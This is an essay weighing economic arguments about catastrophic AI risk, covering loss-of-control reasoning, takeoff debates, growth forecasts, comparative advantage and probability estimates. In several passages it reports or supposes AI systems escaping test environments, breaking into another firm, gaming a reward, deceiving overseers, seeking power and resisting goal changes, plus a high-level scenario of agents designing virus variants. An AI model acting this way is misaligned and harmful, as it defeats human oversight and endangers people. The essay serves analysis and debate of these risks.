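# Economic arguments for and against believing claims of catastrophic AI risk

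## What is being claimed, and why do economists have a say?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill most or all of humanity, or end human control of the future. Before there was an AI industry, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, each raised a version of this idea (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It reached a wide public in 2023. That March, an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, issued new warnings in September 2026, and analysts who spoke to ABC News for *What are the top threats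 posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply over how likely such a catastrophe is.

Economists have only begun to take up the subject. In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, gave a lecture intended to draw more of economists' attention to extinction risk (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists can say a good deal about how firms behave when other people bear the risk, and about how to weigh a small chance of a very large loss, but they can't use economics to determine whether a computer program will come to resist its makers.

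### What "AI risk" covers

The more immediate dangers that the phrase covers are accidents and cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the open internet. ABC News reported that a swarm of about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) then broke into Hugging Face, another AI firm. Legislators have begun to count the worst events of this sort as catastrophes. One example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", which starts at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious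 crime without human supervision, or evaded control.

Surveys of forecasters often define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. That would be more than 800 million people, about sixteen million times the Californian threshold.

A different claim is that AI could help people cause mass death. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tells a story for each case. In one, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen across the world and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff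 and to bargain with, but the bargaining fails.

Another claimed risk is loss of control to the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This loss can be active, when a system evades or resists oversight, or passive, when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Critch and Tsimerman describe an unintended extinction of the passive kind, in which robots become the main producers and consumers, land earns more under solar panels than under crops, and people starve because they cannot compete for the remaining food.

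However, loss of control might not lead to extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that people would survive. Existential risk therefore includes both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can do damage that nobody ordered. It says nothing about whether a terrorist could make a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions, and it bears on loss of control only so far as it supports some step in the argument for it. Economists who enter the field have to make the same separation, and *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* treats "which risk?" as a core question for any researcher. (Transformative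 AI is AI that changes living standards or economic growth at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

### The argument for loss of control

In its active form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, perhaps quite suddenly, once AI does most of the work of designing its own successors.
2. These systems will pursue goals, and their developers will have no reliable way to make sure that the goals are the intended ones.
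3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually reach it more surely if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops others from interfering.
4. People will give such systems enough access to money, computers and infrastructure to act on this, and will not be able to outwit them afterwards.
5. Humans will then lose control for good, and many or all of them may die, either because they are in the way or because the systems put the resources they live on to other uses.

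*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning and records 14 of this general form, from 12 speakers. Four speakers give a shorter version, in which people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them.

AI systems have already pursued unintended goals on a small scale. Developers once trained an agent to collect points in a computer boat race, expecting it to try to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points. A sceptical Brookings commentary from July 2025 retells the case. It calls superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in virtually every field) a remote prospect, based on the AI agents of that time, but also says that building such systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on the problem of unintended goals.

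The claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power is more contested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. Controlling more resources would help it do the job, even if it had no wish for power in the human sense. Researchers have seen something similar in a game of hide-and-seek between AI agents, where the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barriers, though controlling the blocks was not their objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the view that rational agents with most possible goals have, in a certain sense, a default tendency to seek power. But it adds that the argument for catastrophe needs two further premises, that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before release and that superhuman agents seeking power together could do catastrophic harm.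 It also concedes to two critics, Gallow and Thorstad, that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof of the tendency.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that the argument relies on, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself elsewhere. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Most of the studies pointed towards danger, but none of their results carried over convincingly from the laboratory to real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 break-ins.

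The conclusion needs every step, so a sceptic has to reject only one. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Whether people will give AI enough access depends more on firms and governments than on machines. Bengio and colleagues point to economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage for early adopters as reasons they might.

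### Two senses of "credible"

Calling a warning credible can mean that the event is likely or that the person giving the warning deserves trust, and one can be true without the other. For example, a roofer who would earn money from the repair may be right that a roof will not last the winter, and a neighbour with nothing to sell may be wrong when saying in good faith that it is sound.

Public argument about AI often moves from doubting a warning to concluding that there is no danger. When warnings by Anthropic staff drew wide attention in September 2026, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column for an economics readership, remarked that cynics could see why laboratories might talk up their technology ahead of likely stock-market flotations. That is a reason to give the laboratories' word less weight, but not a reason to think that AI is safe. Someone who learns that a witness has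 a motive to exaggerate should, at most, return to what they believed before the witness spoke and look for other evidence.

Knowing that a speaker is honest also does little to show how likely a catastrophe is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he doesn't know how worried to be, and that until recently he relied on the first objections that came to mind, which have well-known replies. A reader can believe all of this and still have no better estimate of the probability. By contrast, Peter Slattery of MIT addressed the claim itself when he told ABC News that it is very uncertain how feasible a loop of self-improving AI would be. His remark would carry the same weight if it came from someone with shares to sell.

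### Ten percent of what?

Many people who estimate the danger call their number P(doom), the probability they give to an existential catastrophe from AI. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things the term can mean: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that, if someone builds superintelligence, we die shortly afterward.

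Suppose a pollster asks Ann and Ben how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and both say 10 percent. Ann means the chance of extinction within the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate (the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before) of about 1 percent. Ben means the chance of extinction over the next hundred years if someone builds superintelligence. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will, and he sees no danger otherwise, so his overall figure for the century is 5 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. The pollster records the same answer from both, although Ann's estimate of the yearly risk is twenty times Ben's.

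The confusion can also lead people who agree to argue. One of King's commenters imagines two speakers who both expect humanity to lose power but survive. One reports a P(doom) of 90 percent and the other 5 percent, because only the first counts losing power as doom.

Real forecasts also depend on the event chosen. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median AI researcher gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, depending on the question's wording.

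### The economist's questions

Once the event and the period are clear, an economist can first ask whether ordinary economic forces would prevent the scenario. In the story of starvation among the solar panels, for instance, people must first lose nearly everything that gives them a claim on food: wages, savings, land and votes. If the scenario holds up, the economist can ask what forecasts and market prices imply about its likelihood, and then who gains from the warning. Who gains bears on the speaker's trustworthiness but cannot replace the inquiry into likelihood. The remaining practical questions are whether markets would supply enough safety without being made to, and what prevention would be worth.

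The question about markets depends partly on externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the people making the decision do not take it into account. A householder who burns garden waste saves the price of having it taken away, but the smoke drifts over the neighbours' washing. An AI company that releases a model early collects the extra revenue, while most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

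Safety from extinction is also a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for everyone in the street, including those who paid nothing, so each resident has a reason to wait for somebody else to buy it. Similarly, a country that removed the risk of extinction from AI would pay the whole cost, while its rivals would also benefit. Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury applies both ideas across borders and generations to explain why governments, as well as markets, are likely to spend too little on safety, because people not yet born have a great deal at stake but cannot pay for it.

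The value of prevention depends first on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A cyclist with a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $1,000 bicycle faces an expected loss of $20 a year. By this measure, a lock that removed the risk would be worth buying at $15 a year but not at $50. Gowers similarly calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure depends entirely on the assumed 0.1 percent reduction. It is also an average, which no actual outcome would match, because extinction either happens or does not.

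In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones frames the question in terms of national income, and his answer also depends on the probability. If Ann and Ben place the same value on lives and decide by expected value alone, Ann should be willing to pay about twenty times as much as Ben to eliminate this year's risk.

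## Does economics make the catastrophe scenarios themselves unlikely?

Economists who doubt the argument for loss of control tend to question how fast AI would advance and whether it would have a motive to get rid of people. In the usual argument, AI pulls far ahead of people quite suddenly, but economies tend to grow slowly because most products need many different inputs, some of which are hard to hurry. Very unequal parties can also profit from trade, so a superior AI might gain more by dealing with people than by getting rid of them.

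### Bottlenecks

Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to inspect a bridge, nine at a desk and one underneath the bridge. If a program does the desk work instantly, she still has to spend an hour under each bridge, so she can inspect at most ten in the time one used to take, however capable the program becomes. In general, if a share s of the working time becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). That factor is 2 when s is 50 percent, 10 when s is 90 percent, and 100 when s is 99 percent.

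A whole economy can fall short of this limit, since ten times as many inspections are of little use if the repair crews are no faster. It can also exceed the limit, because people look for ways around bottlenecks, for example by flying a drone under the bridge. The limit disappears if machines can do every task, because no slow steps remain.

Even if bottlenecks firmly limit how much AI can increase output, they don't limit how soon the increase comes. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year needs about 93 years to grow tenfold. If AI caused the same growth within a decade, most people would call it an explosion.

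### The case against a sudden takeoff

The best-known dispute over takeoff speed (how quickly AI would go from weaker than people to far stronger) was in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprinted their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. As Hanson summarised it, Yudkowsky thought a single AI could go within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world.

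Yudkowsky's reason was a feedback loop. Human brains invented farming, science and computers, but they did not redesign themselves. An AI that understood its own code could also improve itself. One of Yudkowsky's models supposes that computers double in speed every two years when humans do the research. If the researchers instead run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, Yudkowsky expected very fast growth until some physical limit intervened.

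Hanson replied that growth theory is full of such loops. More people have more ideas, and cheaper transport creates bigger markets, which pay for better transport. These loops usually produce steady growth, because people pick the easy ideas first. In the example above, if each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the faster researchers only keep pace and the doublings stay two years apart. Hanson counted three lasting jumps in the growth rate in human history, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He compared forecasts of an explosion to dot-com business plans in which sales grow slowly and then soar.

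Hanson also cited a test case from the 1960s, when the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that set out to build computer tools for building better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count as a test, because the better tools did not improve the team's brains.

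Hanson found it hardest to believe that the explosion would be local. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, he asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else put together. If better software speeds up the writing of software, it does so outside the project too, and a project that keeps its improvements secret gives up the income from selling them. Hanson also argued that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compared expecting a local explosion to hearing in the year 1000 that industry was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it alone.

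This is a strong argument against one machine taking over the world from a basement, and by 2023 Hanson put the probability of that scenario at "much less than one percent". *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that the scenario requires an advance that is sudden, broadly useful and secret, each of which is rare on its own, and that the owners of a profitable AI would surely notice if its goals changed radically. The last point is the weakest. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that developers do not know what their models can do during training, or for some time afterwards.

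But Hanson also expected much faster growth. The same reply quotes his forecast that, some time in the next few centuries, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. So the two men disagreed less about whether machines would transform the economy than about whether one project would own the result. The evidence so far supports Hanson on ownership. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith observed in 2026 that no AI company seemed to have had a monopoly, even briefly.

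Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than to argue that AIs as a group won't outrun humans. Competition among a thousand AI systems protects people only if some of those systems have a reason to keep people around.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus (2015) used data to study the question of speed in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defines a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because computing keeps improving. In his model, this depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, while an elasticity below 1 means that the inputs mostly have to be used together, like a bicycle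 frame and its wheels.

When one input grows without limit, the effect on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard production formula is Y = (0.9K^r + 0.1L^r)^(1/r), where Y is output, K is machines, L is labour and r = (e − 1)/e for an elasticity of e. If K and L both start at 1 and K rises a millionfold while L stays fixed, output rises just under tenfold with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 600,000-fold with an elasticity of 1.25.

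In the second case machines come to account for nearly all production, and since machines also produce machines, growth feeds on itself. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years, although the rate of invention never changed. He then looked for signs that the United States was on such a path. In a draft with data up to about 2014 he found the following:

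| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, so undecided |
| Rising productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, slowly |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology a rising share of all capital | Yes, but far from dominant |
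| Rapid growth that official statistics miss | No broad evidence |

When Nordhaus extended the two favourable trends, growth took about a century or longer to pass 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, which slightly overstates the result because one of the four was undecided.

The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in 2014. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s because they assume that the elasticity stays constant as machines get cheaper, and AI researchers are trying to change it by building systems that can take over whole jobs. Nordhaus recognised this problem, noting that going from two pilots in an aeroplane to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit.

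### What economists now expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the economists $100 an hour. It treats how capable AI will be and what that would do to the economy as separate questions, though people often conflate them.

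Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that now takes years takes it days or months. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent.

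Their growth forecasts were much more modest. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, both in the years up to 2030 and in those up to 2050. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecasts rose to 3.3 and 3.5 percent. So even assuming machines that outdo people at most things, these economists expected growth only about as fast as in the 1990s, the last decade in which US growth exceeded 3.5 percent. The AI experts' median forecast under rapid progress was 5.3 percent by 2050, which is higher but still not explosive.

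The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, groups the economists' reasons. Many were bottlenecks, such as the need for human labour in some sectors, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades firms took to get much out of electricity and personal computers. Other economists mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

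These forecasts may be weak evidence. The sample was younger and more European than the economists the researchers set out to reach, although reweighting for this changed little, and only two of the 69 respondents came from the group of famous economists. The respondents were also very unsure: the median economist's range for annual growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Some theorists are far more optimistic about growth. The paper cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

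The growth figures are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2050, and otherwise expects growth of about 3.5 percent, will report a median of about 3.5 percent. Even the bottom of that person's range need not include extinction, because it leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes. A forecast of mass death therefore requires asking about it directly. Some of the economists did mention existential risk, social collapse and war as extreme possibilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

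### When AI does the research

The most direct reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI is taking over the work of improving AI. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would soon run from end to end without people. An analyst at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was more guarded. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. That increase came within months of a survey in which economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030, though their scenario also required very capable robots.

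Research has bottlenecks too. If writing code takes 60 percent of the time in an AI project and running experiments takes 40 percent, instant code makes the project at most two and a half times as fast. Hanson thought that most advances in software had waited for cheaper hardware, because the good ideas already existed. The Redwood forecast is that progress will be greatest on programming tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Much research needs more new ideas or produces results that are harder to check.

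AI that does AI research makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but not certain. It also weakens the comparison with Engelbart, whose tools never did his team's thinking. The size of both effects depends on what remains slow once AI writes the code, and chips and electricity are the obvious candidates.

### Harm without a boom

A catastrophe could happen before any of this does. Bottlenecks hold back production because a producer needs every input at once, but destruction can require far less. Growing a crop takes seed, rain, fuel and a working tractor, while burning it takes only a match. An AI system would not need to be able to do jobs like plumbing before it could help a terrorist design a pathogen, and nothing unusual would show up in the national accounts beforehand.

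The economist Charles Jones seems to have moved towards this view. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, Smith reported that Jones used to expect AI's greatest benefits and worst dangers to arrive together, and now expects the dangers first. This account is second-hand, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Spreading a new disease takes less than curing most existing ones, which requires laboratories, trials, factories and doctors.

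Bottlenecks offer some protection against an AI that acts for itself. Smith points out that such a system could not safely kill people until it controlled the mines, the chip plants and the factories that make its robots, because it would depend on people to supply it. Smith thinks robots are still too rudimentary to replace those people and that AI will need human labor for years. This protection is temporary, however, and it restrains only a system that aims to keep existing, not a person who wants everyone dead.

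### Would a superior AI trade with people?

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, an economist would still hesitate to call people useless, because of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade whenever their relative costs differ, even if one of them is better at every task.

For example, an AI with its robots might produce 100 designs or carry out 20 repairs in an hour, while a person might produce one design or carry out two repairs. In the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could produce five designs, but the person could produce only half a design. They agree to trade two designs for each repair. The person spends an hour on two repairs and gets four designs in return, instead of the one they could have produced in that hour. The AI produces the four designs in 2.4 minutes, whereas the two repairs would have taken it six minutes, so it saves 3.6 minutes.

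That margin is small. If the AI needs four minutes to explain the job and check the result, it is better off making the repairs itself. Yudkowsky once suggested that AIs might see humans as "statue-slow". The slower people are compared with the AI, the more the time spent dealing with them matters.

The example also leaves out what the person needs to live on. The AI will never pay more for an hour of human work than the value of the six minutes of its own time that the work saves. If machine time is scarce and sells for $500 an hour, a person can earn up to $50 an hour. If factories keep making machines until machine time costs $10 an hour, the most a person can earn is $1 an hour. Food might also cost more than before, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar panels. Comparative advantage implies only that people do at least as well by trading as by refusing to. A farmer with secure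 land could eat without trading, but somebody who owned only their labour could not.

Economic models differ on which case to expect. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages soar even as workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero, because labour always remains a separate input to production. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. Smith expects plentiful, well-paid jobs even alongside vastly superhuman AI, which would require something to keep machine time scarce or to reserve some work for people.

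All of this assumes that the AI has to pay for what it wants. People trade for things they cannot easily take, and comparative advantage does not determine whether an AI could easily take what humans have. Hanson argued that AIs would respect human property out of self-interest, because they would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to endanger the institutions behind those rights. Yudkowsky thought AIs could trivially agree to exclude humans from those rights. Hanson replied that most economists disagreed, and that it is far from easy to exterminate one group while preserving the institutions that protect the rest.

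History offers little reassurance that AIs that enforce property rights among themselves would also respect those of humans. European settlers in America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while they dispossessed the people already living there, and Smith compares an AI that no longer needs humans to those settlers. The settlers could do this because everyone could tell who was in which group, and humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart. Hanson's argument is stronger if AIs work for human owners, sue each other in human courts and hold shares in the same companies as humans, because then no one could remove the humans without breaking the AIs' own contracts. Whether humans and AIs are this closely connected when AI becomes strong enough to dispossess humans depends partly on the law.

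### Gans's argument

The economist Joshua Gans makes a different argument, which people easily confuse with the one from trade. It concerns the value of AI to people, not the value of people to AI. Gans wrote it after a conference on the economics of transformative AI, where quite a few participants feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone to protect itself. It goes like this:

1. People are not slowing down AI development, because its economic value is too high.
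2. The fear is that a superintelligence will kill people because it believes that they threaten its existence.
3. But people have no reason to threaten something that they find so valuable.
4. So while a superintelligence remains valuable to people, it has no need to kill them.

Gans concludes that a superintelligence would have to lose its economic value to us before it had this motive, and concedes that it may.

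AI's value helps to explain why development continues, but "people" here covers many parties with different interests. A company might keep AI running because its rivals do, even if it wishes everyone would stop. A government at war might bomb a data centre because the enemy finds it valuable. Armies attack oil refineries even though they are worth a great deal.

The economic value of AI also gives developers a reason to replace each system rather than preserve it, since they retire models when better ones come along. Owners of a valuable machine that misbehaves will usually try to repair it, but if the machine is an AI with its own goals, a repair that changes those goals could be as unwelcome to it as being switched off.

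The claim about motive is the narrowest part, since an AI that wanted people's resources would not need to feel threatened to act against them. Even an AI that cared only about its survival might prefer to act while people still trusted it, if it expected to become less valuable later.

The argument is still useful against one scenario, in which a superintelligence strikes first in self-defence. A profitable superintelligence whose owners are happy with it has no obvious reason to do that, and anyone who thinks it would has to explain what threatens it. Gans thinks the significant risks come earlier, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

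### What changed Noah Smith's mind

Smith started out as a sceptic but ended up with much the same worry. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) listed ways humanity could die quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and found no plausible route to any of them from a large language model (the technology behind chatbots). Smith argued that such a model only talked, and only when asked. A terrorist might learn from it how to make a weapon, but could also learn this from a determined search of the literature. As late as December 2025, *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) compared people who speculate about a godlike AI to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills.

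About two months later, Smith was much more worried. He had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that a model able to write it could act as an agent. One danger he saw was starvation. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and if AI comes to write all of it, a malicious update could stop the harvest when few people remember how to program. He does not rank this risk very high, because with many competing AIs around, people could probably use another one to fix the damage.

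The top scenario on Smith's list is a person asking an AI agent to create a plague. In the version he gave Shapira, an angry teenager has agents set up a shell company, design a hundred deadly variants of a virus and order them from a laboratory that may itself be run by agents. Smith cites a test of practical laboratory problem-solving in which PhD-level virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise and OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8 percent. He admits that he is not a biologist and does not know whether the scheme would work. According to the answer he got from a newer model, automation does not remove the biological constraints, and somebody would still have to test a new virus in the real world, so an attacker would face a bottleneck too.

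In the interview with Shapira, Smith put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10 percent, and agreed that this was about ten times his earlier figure. His reasons deserve more attention than the number, which he reached partly by arguing with AI models until their estimate rose from 1.5 percent to 10. He still thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligence would decide to kill everyone, because it would have so little reason to do so. News of AI agents that disobey reassures him a little, since it gives society an early warning and suggests that an AI might not obey a user who wanted to kill people. His change of mind is therefore evidence about the risk of people using AI as a weapon, and hardly bears on the argument for loss of control.

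One part of his reasoning, though, applies to both. Smith expects "brute economic forces" to remove people from any process that can run without them, including in biology laboratories. The employee who checks an order before the machine makes the virus slows the work down, as the engineer under the bridge does, so a laboratory that competes on speed has the same reason to drop the check.

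## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Most estimates of the risk are considered opinions, including Noah Smith's 10 percent, which he reached partly by arguing with AI models. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a paper in a refereed scientific journal with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 could offer only a report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the well-informed people he asked did no better. Cowen argued that anyone who puts the probability at 30 percent or more should be able to model the basic mechanics, and that people who think the whole world is at stake should try every format that might persuade others. He granted that the lack of a paper did not make the claims wrong.

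A month later Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. In excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he contrasts AI with Covid and climate change, where anyone can look up a model, decide whether they like it and see how well it fits the data. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reposts the programme's summary of hisview, which includes the political objection that people worried about AI risk are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

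A simple epidemic model illustrates what he was asking for. Suppose each infected person infects two others five days later and then recovers. New cases double every five days, so 100 new cases become 1,600 after twenty days. A critic can dispute the number of infections or the five-day delay, and three weeks later anyone can check the prediction against the case count. People who fear AI could write out their assumptions in the same way, and it would help if more of them did, but they have no comparable count to check their predictions against.

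### The models that exist

Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, answered Cowen in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted. He agreed that the field had not tried hard enough to put its arguments into formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted a formal model would clarify much. In his own paper, he tried to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would want to investigate further, whether they put the probability at 10 percent or 90 percent.

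Ngo's paper was one of three that Cowen had dismissed as not close to what he wanted. Another, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, splits the argument into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Applied to the five-step argument for loss of control, this method gives the conclusion a probability of about 8 percent if each step has a 60 percent chance of being true, given the steps before it. The result is about 33 percent if each step has an 80 percent chance, and 59 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Two people who differ modestly about every step can therefore reach very different probabilities for the conclusion. The method helps them find where they disagree, but it can't settle who is right about any step, and it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

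One reader of the challenge built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once they are too good at deception for people to oversee. The reader sent it to Cowen, and both agreed that it was not real evidence. Another commenter thought that any mathematical model at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge. That seems too strong, since building even a crude model can reveal a bad assumption. But people rely on judgement for other dangers. Few dismiss the risk of nuclear war, even though physicists can model only the explosion in detail and nobody has a reliable equation for whether a government will start a war.

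Cowen told EconTalk that there was not "a single model", which is fair only if he meant a model of the catastrophe itself. By 2023 researchers had built several models of when very capable AI would arrive. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, reviews them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and reached a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson added the effect of AI that speeds up AI research and reached 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These models have explicit inputs that anyone can change, but they estimate only when such an AI would arrive, so someone who accepts the date still has to work out what the AI would do.

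Most economic models can't estimate the probability of doom because they take it as an input, as Charles Jones's does. Calculating the probability at which a precaution breaks even doesn't help. The cyclist with the $1,000 bicycle could work out that a $15-a-year lock only just pays for itself if the risk of theft is 1.5 percent a year, and still not know how likely theft is. Likewise, an economics paper could pass peer review with a high P(doom) in its equations and contain no evidence for that number.

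### Does ignorance justify a low number?

Cowen also argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, just as no one at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. He added that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

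The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty should not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, would not establish a 1 percent probability for that motive unless all hundred were equally likely.

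Base rates, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, are not much better here. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming, and none of them killed humanity, so the base rate looks like zero. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, so the base rate looks like 100 percent. Choosing between these rates requires deciding whether advanced AI is more like an invention or a new species, which is most of what the two sides already disagree about.

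Alexander's rule for total ignorance is to say 50 percent, which has the same problem as the list of alien motives. A person who knows nothing about AI could say 50 percent by dividing the future into extinction and no extinction, or 25 percent by dividing it into extinction, survival under the control of AI, survival after a collapse, and none of these. Ignorance therefore supports a high number no better than a low one. Alexander's own estimate of extinction is 33 percent, which he says came from long thought about the question.

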